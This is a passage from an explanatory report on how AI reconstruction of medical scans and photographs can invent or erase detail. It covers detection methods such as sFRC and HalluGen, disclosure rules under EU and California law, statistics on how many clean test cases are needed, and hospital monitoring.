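| Sample disagreement | A model that can draw many samples, with a sound prior | Added or missing details on which samples differ | False details that all samples share |
| Conformal ranges | Known cases from the same population and scanner | Quantities that the model often gets wrong | Errors limited to rare patients or a few pixels |
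| CHEM | Calibration cases and the true image | False shapes and textures in test images | Errors common enough to widen the ranges |
| CT confidence set | Raw photon counts and an accurate scanner model | Details that make the counts very improbable | Details with little or no effect on the counts |
| AQuA | Pictures from good and failed networks, and a network that reverses the staining | Pictures that resemble a failed network's output | Isolated errors by a good network |

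For a new CT scan, a hospital could combine three of these methods by discarding samples that contradict the photon counts, mapping the disagreement among the rest, and calibrating the map on recent local patients. Each step corrects a different weakness, but a false detail would still go undetected if every sample contained it, it barely affected the counts, and few calibration patients had anything similar.

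To check one suspicious detail, a radiologist could instead use the pasting test that Iagaru and colleagues applied to the cyst. It tests whether an image without the detail would also fit the measurements. The result doesn't depend on how likely each image is under the model, so the test can expose a guess that all the samples share. But it works only for linear forward models, and someone must first suspect the detail and choose a realistic alternative.

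## Telling users what was invented

Software that has found a doubtful detail still has to tell the person who relies on the image. A disclosure can convey three different messages. For an MRI scan at eightfold acceleration, they might be:

- **That a model was used:** a network reconstructed this scan.
- **How much it could have changed:** the scanner recorded only an eighth of the data.
- **Which details lack support:** the measurements cannot confirm the bright spot beside the left ventricle.

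Only the last message helps a radiologist decide whether the spot is disease. Most labels and most of the marks that disclosure laws require show only that a model was used.

### Noise removal and invented faces

Suppose a website carries 1,000 photographs that AI has processed. In 950 of them the software removed some noise, and in 50 it invented a face. If all 1,000 have the same "AI" label, a viewer knows only that each has a 5% chance of containing an invented face. Labeling just the 50 would be far more useful, but the website would need a rule for telling the two groups apart.

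Disclosure should depend on how much of the output the input determined, not on the name of the operation. A program that mostly smooths edges when it doubles the width of a sharp portrait has to invent the eyelids when it enlarges a face from 16 pixels across to 1,024. Noise removal is usually harmless in a holiday photograph, but in the earlier example of low-dose CT it erased most of the liver lesions. The acceleration factor of an MRI scan and the original size in pixels of an enlarged photograph are rough guides to how much the input determined, and a label could easily include either.

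### Records attached to files

Content Credentials are provenance records, which describe where a file came from and what happened to it. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The process is:

1. The program that saves an image writes a record of what it did, such as generating the picture or editing an existing one.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the record.
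3. It signs the record with a cryptographic key.
4. The viewer's software later recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

A mismatch means that somebody has changed the image or the record. A match shows who signed the record and that the image has not changed since, but not that the image is accurate. The record can also include a hash of the unedited original. This hash can confirm that a file later produced in court is the original, but it cannot be used to recreate the original.

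Anyone can remove the record, as C2PA acknowledges in an explanation cited in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can also remove it by accident, and screenshots never include it. Some companies therefore add an invisible watermark to the pixels or keep a fingerprint of the image in a database, and software can use either to find the lost record. But some marking methods do not yet reliably survive compression, added noise or a change of file type, according to the sponsor's statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

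Cropping can make a watermark misleading. If a phone invents the background behind a real person and someone crops out the background, a watermark may still identify the picture as AI-made, although nothing invented remains. C2PA's standard allows a program to list the regions it changed, which would help if the cropping software kept the list up to date. Even then, the list wouldn't show whether the data support the changes.

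### Medical image headers and manuals

Hospitals store scans in DICOM, a format that attaches a header of named fields to the pixels. The Image Type field begins with ORIGINAL if the pixels are based on source data and DERIVED if software calculated them from another image. A network that sharpens a finished CT image therefore produces a DERIVED image, while one that reconstructs an MRI scan directly from k-space produces an ORIGINAL image, no matter how many unmeasured lines it fills in.

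DICOM's newer Synthetic Data field records whether any of an image's content is artificial rather than a faithful representation of acquired data. A fast MRI scan doesn't fit either answer well, because it is based on the patient's data but partly guessed. Manufacturers can explain the processing in a free-text field, Derivation Description. Once a program has flagged an image as having gone through lossy compression, DICOM forbids later programs from resetting that flag. A similar permanent flag could record learned reconstruction and the acceleration factor.

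The header stays with the DICOM file when hospitals exchange it, but it is lost when the image is exported as a JPEG for a presentation. Software that anonymises scans may delete the header's free text. These fields help radiologists only if their viewing program displays them.

A warning in the device's manual is further from the image. The US rule on prescription devices, 21 CFR 801.109, requires labelling to cover relevant hazards, side effects and precautions. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks. A manual can warn that a network may erase small lesions at high acceleration, but it can't identify a doubtful spot in one patient's scan. Xerox's warning about substituted characters had a similar weakness, because people who later received the scans would never see it.

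### Showing doubt in the image itself

| Method | After copying, cropping or export | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Stays with an exact copy, but not with a screenshot | Open the file in software that checks it |
| Invisible watermark | May survive compression and cropping | Run the right detector |
| Visible label | Survives a screenshot, but cropping can remove it | Notice it and know what it covers |
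| DICOM header | Stays with the DICOM file, but not with a JPEG | Display the relevant fields |
| Device manual | Was never attached to the image | Remember it while reading |
| Unprocessed image alongside | Lost if somebody sends only one of the pair | Compare the two |
| Uncertainty overlay | Lost if the export leaves out its layer | Know what the colours mean |
| Several reconstructions | Lost if somebody keeps only one | Decide whether the differences matter |
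| Visible blank | Survives unless later software fills it | Accept the gap or find another source |

Showing the unprocessed image beside the processed one works best when the reader can interpret both. In the two-pixel example, a reader who sees (5, 5) beside (9, 1) can tell that the edge came from the prior. For low-dose CT, the hospital can display a conventional reconstruction of the same data, as Kim and colleagues recommended for experienced readers of stroke scans. At eightfold MRI acceleration, the unprocessed image may have so much overlapping anatomy that the comparison helps little.

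A coloured overlay can direct attention to one spot, but it can also hide the anatomy beneath it, so readers need to be able to switch it off. They also need to know whether red means that brightness varies widely between samples or that a lesion has a high probability of being false. An unmarked area may still contain a false detail that all the samples share.

Showing several reconstructions lets users see which details are uncertain, but a few random samples may all omit a rare lesion. It would be better to show the most probable image beside a realistic alternative that would change the diagnosis, and to state the probability of each if the software can estimate it reliably.

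A blank, such as "[inaudible]" in a transcript, is the most durable warning because it is part of the content and remains when somebody pastes the text into an email. But a program that summarises the transcript may guess the missing word, and an image enhancer may fill in a patch that an earlier program deliberately left blurred.

### European Union law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

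EU law requires companies that provide generative systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read and detect. Organisations and professionals who use these systems must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. People using the systems for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything. If somebody in the EU asks a chatbot to show a masked suspect's face and posts the image for fun, the chatbot's provider has to mark the file, but the person posting it doesn't have to label it.

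Providers don't have to mark output if the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list examples:

| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Noise reduction and sharpening that leave the meaning unchanged | Replacing or substantially modifying a face |
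| Filling in pixels for "enhanced clarity" | Adding or removing objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Extreme colour changes that alter the message |
| Transcribing or translating | Summarising |
| Image reconstruction within medical devices | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

The guidelines are meant to separate removing noise from inventing a face, but several of the operations they exempt can invent content. Colouring an old photograph requires guesses, because a grey pixel supplies one number and a colour needs three. Covington reported that an earlier draft would have required marks for colouring and translation. The guidelines also treat transcription as leaving the meaning unchanged, which is wrong when a program like Whisper inserts a sentence nobody spoke. An enlarged face could count as either pixel filling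 or a substantial modification, depending on how much the program made up. The Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment, and its guidelines do not bind courts.

The exemption for medical reconstruction is easier to defend. A hospital already knows which scanner it bought, so a radiologist would learn little from a hidden "AI" mark. But the exemption also means that Article 50 does nothing to identify unsupported details in scans, which is left to device rules and the hospital.

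Viewers may never see even a required mark if they don't look for it. The law requires providers to supply the information by "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment somebody chooses to check the file. Deepfake labels, by contrast, must be noticeable without special tools.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, describes one way to comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, explains that providers who sign the code will use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and will avoid deliberately removing marks from files their systems process. IPTC believes only C2PA's technology currently meets the metadata requirements. People may still have to try each company's detector in turn, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together.

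The EU offers optional icons for visible labels that distinguish fully generated content from partly modified content. A "modified" icon is more informative than a general "AI" icon, but it could refer to either a replaced sky or a replaced face.

### California law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the state rewrote it within two months. Senate Bill 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 and reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their generative systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must include the provider, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content, but it need not include what the system altered or how much. The Act does not require disclosures in text.

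The duty excludes "minor modification", which includes sharpening, scaling, cropping and denoising. Unlike the European guidelines, the exclusion does not require that the meaning stay the same. Read literally, "scaling" could cover a generative program that enlarges a 16-pixel face and invents its features, though a court might decide that the legislature meant only ordinary resizing.

The new law also dropped a requirement that providers offer users a visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the free tool for checking hidden disclosures remains, and that the law now covers providers of any size. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*. This should reduce the loss of provenance data when people upload pictures,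 but screenshots will still lack it.

### Whether labels change what people do

CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that the Commission tested its icons on users and found that people recognised the basic icon better when it came with a word such as "modified". A viewer who recognises a label may still draw the wrong conclusion from it or ignore it.

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments, with 4,976 people in the US and UK, that randomly labelled news headlines as AI-generated. The label lowered belief in the headlines and willingness to share them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. A "false" label had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. If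 viewers treat labelled photographs the same way, labelling every denoised photograph would make them doubt accurate ones.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. They moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, how accurate people judged them to be, or whether people intended to share them. This result may not carry over to enhanced photographs, because readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but viewers can't judge whether an invented nose is accurate just by looking at it.

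Neither experiment marked the doubtful part of an image, and the radiology studies described earlier compared different reconstructions rather than the same reconstruction with and without a warning. It is therefore unclear whether an uncertainty overlay would have prevented the false stroke alarms or caused more by drawing attention to harmless old damage.

### Fatigue, false reassurance and blame

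Too many warnings can make readers ignore them all. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans contain a serious false detail. An overlay that marks 8 of those 10 and 20% of the other scans would mark 206 in total, only 4% of them with a serious false detail. A stricter setting might mark 5 of the 10 and 2% of the others, or about 25 scans, a fifth of them with a serious false detail. Readers would catch more errors with the sensitive setting only if they investigated more than five-eighths of its marks. Designers can reduce the number of warnings by marking only protected content, such as possible lesions, and leaving uncertain skin texture unmarked.

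Labels can also make unlabelled images look more trustworthy than they are, which California's sponsor gave as a reason to reconsider visible labels. A missing label is more misleading when fewer labels survive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures contain invented detail. If 80 of them keep their labels, only 2.2% of the unlabelled pictures do. If only 10 keep them, the figure is 9.1%, barely lower than the 10% for all the pictures. Hidden labels have the same problem. A person who runs a checking tool and finds nothing may draw the same false conclusion, so the tool should report "no record found" rather than "authentic".

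The objection about blame is harder to answer with better design. A company that has warned its users can point to the warning after something goes wrong, as Xerox's engineer did when Kriesel published the false digits. European device law limits this defence by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then add protective measures where appropriate, and also provide warnings and training. On that principle, a manufacturer should remove a false detail if it can, rather than leave it in and rely on an overlay to excuse it. Where the measurements can't show whether a detail is real, a warning is justified, but the reader needs a way to act on it, such as the original recording, a conventional reconstruction or time for another scan.

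## Testing for invented detail before and after release

A warning is more useful if the manufacturer knows how often its software invents or erases details. Developers can measure this before release by taking a complete scan, deleting part of the data, running the software on the rest and comparing the result with an image made from all the data. After release, a hospital usually collects only the shorter scan, so it has no complete image for comparison.

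### Why standard scores and test objects miss small errors

The decibel score that appeared in earlier sections is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

Here peak is the highest possible brightness and MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 in a 512-by-512 image, and the only error is faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a score of 40 decibels. Adding a false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, lowers the score to 39.8. Raising the noise to 0.012 instead lowers it to 38.4, although the extra noise would hardly bother a radiologist. A developer who picked the higher-scoring image would therefore pick the one with the false lesion. The structural similarity index (SSIM) has the same weakness when it is averaged over the whole image, as the fastMRI challenge showed.

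Kc and colleagues applied three of the usual scores (SSIM, a squared-error score and FID) to small patches and found no pattern that separated hallucinated patches from sound ones.

Manufacturers also scan phantoms, often uniform blocks containing disks, wires or bars. Engineers designed many of these tests for linear methods, whose response to two objects is the sum of their responses to each alone. If a linear method shows a thin wire sharply, it will show a thin vessel just as sharply. How a network renders a faint spot depends on the spot's surroundings and on the network's training images, so a sharp wire in a uniform block does not predict how the network will render a loop of bowel.

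### Comparing patches ring by ring

Kc and colleagues developed a test called scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC). They had noticed that hallucinations usually occupy small areas and show up mainly at medium spatial frequencies. Broad shapes tend to be right even in a bad reconstruction, and the finest detail is often mostly noise. The test works as follows:

1. Cut the network's image and the reference image into matching patches, for example of 64 by 64 pixels.
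2. Split each patch into stripe patterns with a Fourier transform, and group patterns of similar width into "rings", whatever their direction.
3. Calculate how well the two patches agree in each ring.
4. Moving from broad stripes to fine ones, find the frequency at which agreement drops below a set level, such as 0.5.
5. Flag the patch if the drop comes at or before a second limit, the hallucination threshold.

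The agreement in a ring is

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. If a ring held only the values 3 and 4 in the reference and 4 and 3 in the network's patch, the agreement would be 24/25, or 0.96. With 4 and −3 it would be 0. With 1.5 and 2 it would be 1, because the formula ignores overall strength. A patch that has lost half its contrast evenly can therefore pass.

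To set the hallucination threshold for the CT network that split the bowel, the researchers marked false plaques, indentations and distortions in five images. They found the frequency at which agreement dropped in each marked area and used the highest, 0.35 stripes per millimetre, as the threshold. They later lowered it to 0.33, which still caught all three types. At that setting, the test flags a patch if agreement drops while the stripes are coarser than one every 3 millimetres. For MRI, they instead set the threshold on one image using the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues, and tested it on four others.

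### What the test flagged and missed

The CT test used 188 images, or 12,032 patches. The unfamiliar images were those made with a sharper filter than the training images. SRGAN is the network that split the bowel, and SR-WGAN is a more advanced one:

| | PSNR, familiar images | Patches flagged, familiar images | PSNR, unfamiliar images | Patches flagged, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
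| Bicubic enlargement | 33.9 | 36.8% | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | 36.7 | 3.7% (451) | 33.7 | 6.5% (787) |
| SR-WGAN | 39.9 | 4.2% (502) | 36.1 | 7.5% (901) |

SR-WGAN had the best PSNR but slightly more flagged patches than SRGAN. Kc and colleagues accept that some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

The test measures how faithfully a patch reproduces the reference, so the share it flags is not a hallucination rate in the sense the FDA staff proposed, as the bicubic figures show. Much of what it flagged there was probably blur that a radiologist would recognise. The test also flagged recognisable errors in the MRI results. A plain reconstruction without a network had 1% of its patches flagged with nearly complete data, 11% with half the data and 31% with a third, when overlapping anatomy was easy to see. With a third of the data, a U-Net had 22% flagged and a classical method with a hand-written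 prior had 21%. A person still has to decide whether an error is plausible and whether it matters.

The 22% figure is still informative. The U-Net's images looked clean and scored only 2.4 decibels below the plain reconstruction from nearly complete data, but they had twice as many failed patches as the plain reconstruction from half the data. The researchers and a medical officer reviewed the flagged MRI patches and found anomalies in the great majority, including a lost groove in the brain's surface and a missing dark signal.

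The test also missed errors. A false structure that spans several patches may change each one too little to be flagged. In the CT images, the test missed several hallucinations in one slice but caught them a few slices later, so it works better on a stack of images than on a single one. In MRI, both sFRC and the null-space maps missed some distorted grooves, and each method found errors that the other did not. Patches of 96 pixels or more tended to hide small errors, while patches of 32 pixels or fewer raised more false alarms.

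A result of "no hallucinations" means little unless the threshold is reported with it. On the CT scans from 36 angles, the test flagged nothing at a threshold of 32% of the image's full frequency range. At 48%, and with smaller patches, it flagged several areas, including the bowel errors described earlier. Kc and colleagues suggest plotting the flagged share against the threshold, so that a developer cannot present only a lenient setting.

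The evidence for sFRC is still thin. All the CT super-resolution test images came from one patient, and the five images used to set the threshold came from the same test set. But the method has been available to manufacturers since September 2025 through the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. The entry describes sFRC as a tool for developing CT and MRI products, including those later submitted for FDA clearance, but does not require anyone to use it. It also says that the flagged MRI patches overlapped "fully" with the null-space maps, whereas the paper reports that they mostly did.

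According to both the catalogue and the paper, the main limitation of sFRC is that it needs a reference image. It can test software on complete archived scans, but it can't check a new patient's accelerated scan.

### Other ways to test before release

The Hallucination Index, from Tivnan and colleagues, compares distributions of images using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) · q(x)))

Here p and q are the probabilities of an image x under the reference distribution and under the reconstructions. H runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It summarises a method in one number but does not show where an error is, and Granstedt and colleagues note that choosing a cut-off between faithful and hallucinated images may be difficult. Kc and colleagues found that U-Net images made from a third of the MRI data had a lower, and so better, average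 distance (0.230) than plain reconstructions from nearly complete data (0.264). This result is a reason to be cautious about the measure, but four test images are too few to judge it.

Testing a score properly requires images with errors in known places, and experts can't easily locate the errors themselves. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked hallucinated areas in 50 images and agreed poorly (kappa 0.30, where 1 is perfect). *HalluGen* therefore adds false details on purpose. It restores a brain scan with a diffusion model and pushes the result away from the truth inside a few chosen squares. Some of the false details contradict the measurements and others fit them. The dataset contains 4,350 images. Two experts who tried to tell altered images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time.

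PSNR did little better at separating unaltered images from altered ones. Its AUC (guessing gives 0.5) was 0.59 for details that contradicted the measurements and 0.51 for details that fitted them. Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, SHAFE, which compares patches using a network trained to recognise image content and gives most of the weight to the worst ones. If 99 patches differ from the truth by 0.1 and one differs by 0.9, a plain average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 of an image with no bad patch. A typical strong weighting (a "temperature" of 0.1) gives 0.87. Versions of SHAFE had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.82 on the artificial details. On 300 real outputs they ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, so the weakest version was no better than PSNR.

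Inserting lesions tests a product more directly. The developer adds a lesion to a complete scan, simulates the shorter scan from the altered version, reconstructs it and checks whether the lesion is still there. The lesion is added first because one pasted into the finished image would never pass through the network. Repeating the process without the lesion shows whether the network adds one anyway. This test measures errors only for the chosen lesions, and Kc and colleagues point out that hallucinations are often unpredictable.

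Reader studies have a similar limit, but they are the only tests here that measure whether doctors make better or worse decisions. Granstedt and colleagues add that errors can build up when a hospital connects several AI products. If detection software will analyze the network's images, developers should test the network and the software together.

Perturbation tests, such as the one on two MRI networks described earlier, measure how much a tiny change in the measurements alters the image. Buğday and colleagues suggest using the false details from such tests to train detectors and more stable networks. But the tests don't measure the error rate for ordinary patients. Granstedt and colleagues also note that a large change in the image doesn't show whether the result is plausible enough to fool anyone.

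### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a product has passed all its test cases. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

To show that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 gets a false lesion, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 clean cases. GE's clearance file for its first learned CT product described data from 60 past patients. Even if somebody had checked every image and found no false lesion, the true rate could have been as high as 5%. Each failure raises the number of cases needed:

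| Failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 780 | 7,750 |

The cases have to be independent, and slices from one patient are not, because they share the same anatomy, scanner and settings. If 30 patients supply 100 slices each and failures within a patient have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 slices count as roughly 275 independent cases, and finding no failures only bounds the failure rate at about 1.1%.

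Reviewers may also miss failures. If they catch only 80% of them, a test that finds none needs 3,750 cases instead of 3,000 to support the same conclusion. Expert time soon limits the size of the test. SRGAN had about 2.4 flagged patches per image on familiar data, so testing one image from each of 3,000 patients would produce about 7,200 patches to review. Since experts often disagree about what counts as a hallucination, the developer should set the rules for settling disagreements before the test starts.

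Erased lesions are even harder to test for, because only patients who have the lesion can be used. Showing that a network erases fewer than 1 in 100 lesions of a certain type takes 300 patients with that lesion. If one patient in 200 has it, a hospital would have to scan about 60,000 people to find them. Developers can collect known cases from archives or insert artificial lesions, but archives over-represent lesions that somebody noticed, and artificial ones may be easier to preserve than real ones.

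### What regulators ask for

In the US, a manufacturer can bring reconstruction software to market through a 510(k) submission by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, with the same intended use and comparable safety and effectiveness. This standard sets no maximum rate of false structures. If the older device is a network that erases 1% of small lesions, a new one that does the same could pass as equivalent. Comparing both with conventional images from complete data, as sFRC does, would reveal the shared fault. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt certain software products from part of the 510(k) process (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

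The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft calls for developers to explain how their model is built, test it on representative groups of patients and watch for drift, a change in performance after release. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess generative devices before release and monitor them afterwards. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the January 2025 draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

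The FDA has already finalized its guidance on planned changes to AI devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that describe how a manufacturer will modify a device and assess each modification, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Like all FDA guidance, it is not legally binding.

For a reconstruction network, such a plan should require every retrained version to process the same stored scans as the old one. It should compare the results lesion by lesion, because a new version could recover ten lesions that the old one erased and erase ten others without changing its overall score. The plan could therefore limit how many of the lesions shown by the old version may disappear in the new one.

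In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, among other duties, but it sets no limit on false structures. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed many of these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the duties for AI in medical devices will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, partly because the necessary technical standards are not ready.

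MedTech Europe (2026), an industry group, had argued that the device rules should cover everything because it considers two parallel sets of obligations unnecessary. Lawmakers kept both, but the Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules. For invented detail, the number of laws probably matters less than whether the delayed standards include a test for it.

### Monitoring when no reference scan exists

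A hospital can still check data consistency after release. A growing mismatch may mean that a coil has failed or that a software update has changed the forward model, but the check will not detect false details in the null space.

A detector trained on HalluGen's artificial errors needs only the measurements and the reconstruction as inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.91 for false details that contradicted the measurements, 0.77 for false details that were consistent with them, and 0.73 on real outputs. An AUC of 0.73 is too low for checking individual patients. If the scores for images with and without false details follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital accepts false alarms on 5% of images without false details, the detector would catch about 22% of those with them. Among 100,000 scans, 100 of which contain a serious false detail, it would find about 22 of the 100 and raise about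 5,000 false alarms.

The same detector could still reveal a change. If it normally flags 50 scans in 1,000 and flags 80 after a new scanning protocol, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital should investigate. A gradual change in the patients could also raise the number of flags without any fault in the software.

Hospitals can also track how often radiologists report particular findings. A sudden fall in reported metastases might mean that a new version of the model is erasing them from images. But a normal reporting rate is only weak evidence that the images are accurate, because posterior sampling can produce the right number of lesions overall while placing most of them in the wrong patients' images.

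Later biopsies, operations and scans can reveal individual errors, but the errors found this way are a biased sample. Doctors follow up patients whose images look suspicious, so they are more likely to discover an invented lesion than an erased one.

The most informative option is to keep collecting some complete scans. An MRI department could choose 1% of its patients at random, with their consent, and record all the k-space lines. It would then delete lines to imitate the usual short scan, run the network and compare the two images with sFRC. With 30,000 scans a year and three extra minutes for each complete one, this would take 15 hours of scanner time a year and provide 300 comparisons. If none contained a serious false detail, the rate would probably be below 1%. By pooling their results, ten such hospitals could lower that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 within a year.

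Random sampling would still reveal little about rare diseases. Among those 3,000 patients, about 15 would have a lesion that occurs in one person in 200. Even if the network preserved all 15, it could be erasing up to 18% of such lesions. The hospitals would also need to test the network on stored scans of known cases, and repeat that test whenever the software changed.

A smaller version of the same idea is to record a few extra k-space lines in every scan and withhold them from the network. Software can then calculate what those lines should contain if the network's image is right, and compare the result with the recording. In the two-pixel example, one extra reading of the left pixel would show whether (9, 1) or (2, 8) was correct. A few lines can't reveal every false detail, but they test part of what would otherwise be the null space.

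Hospitals can test the network on CT without exposing patients to the radiation of a complete extra scan, by adding simulated noise to full-dose scans that patients need anyway. For ordinary low-dose scans, they can keep the raw data for a while so that a radiologist who doubts a finding can ask for a conventional reconstruction.
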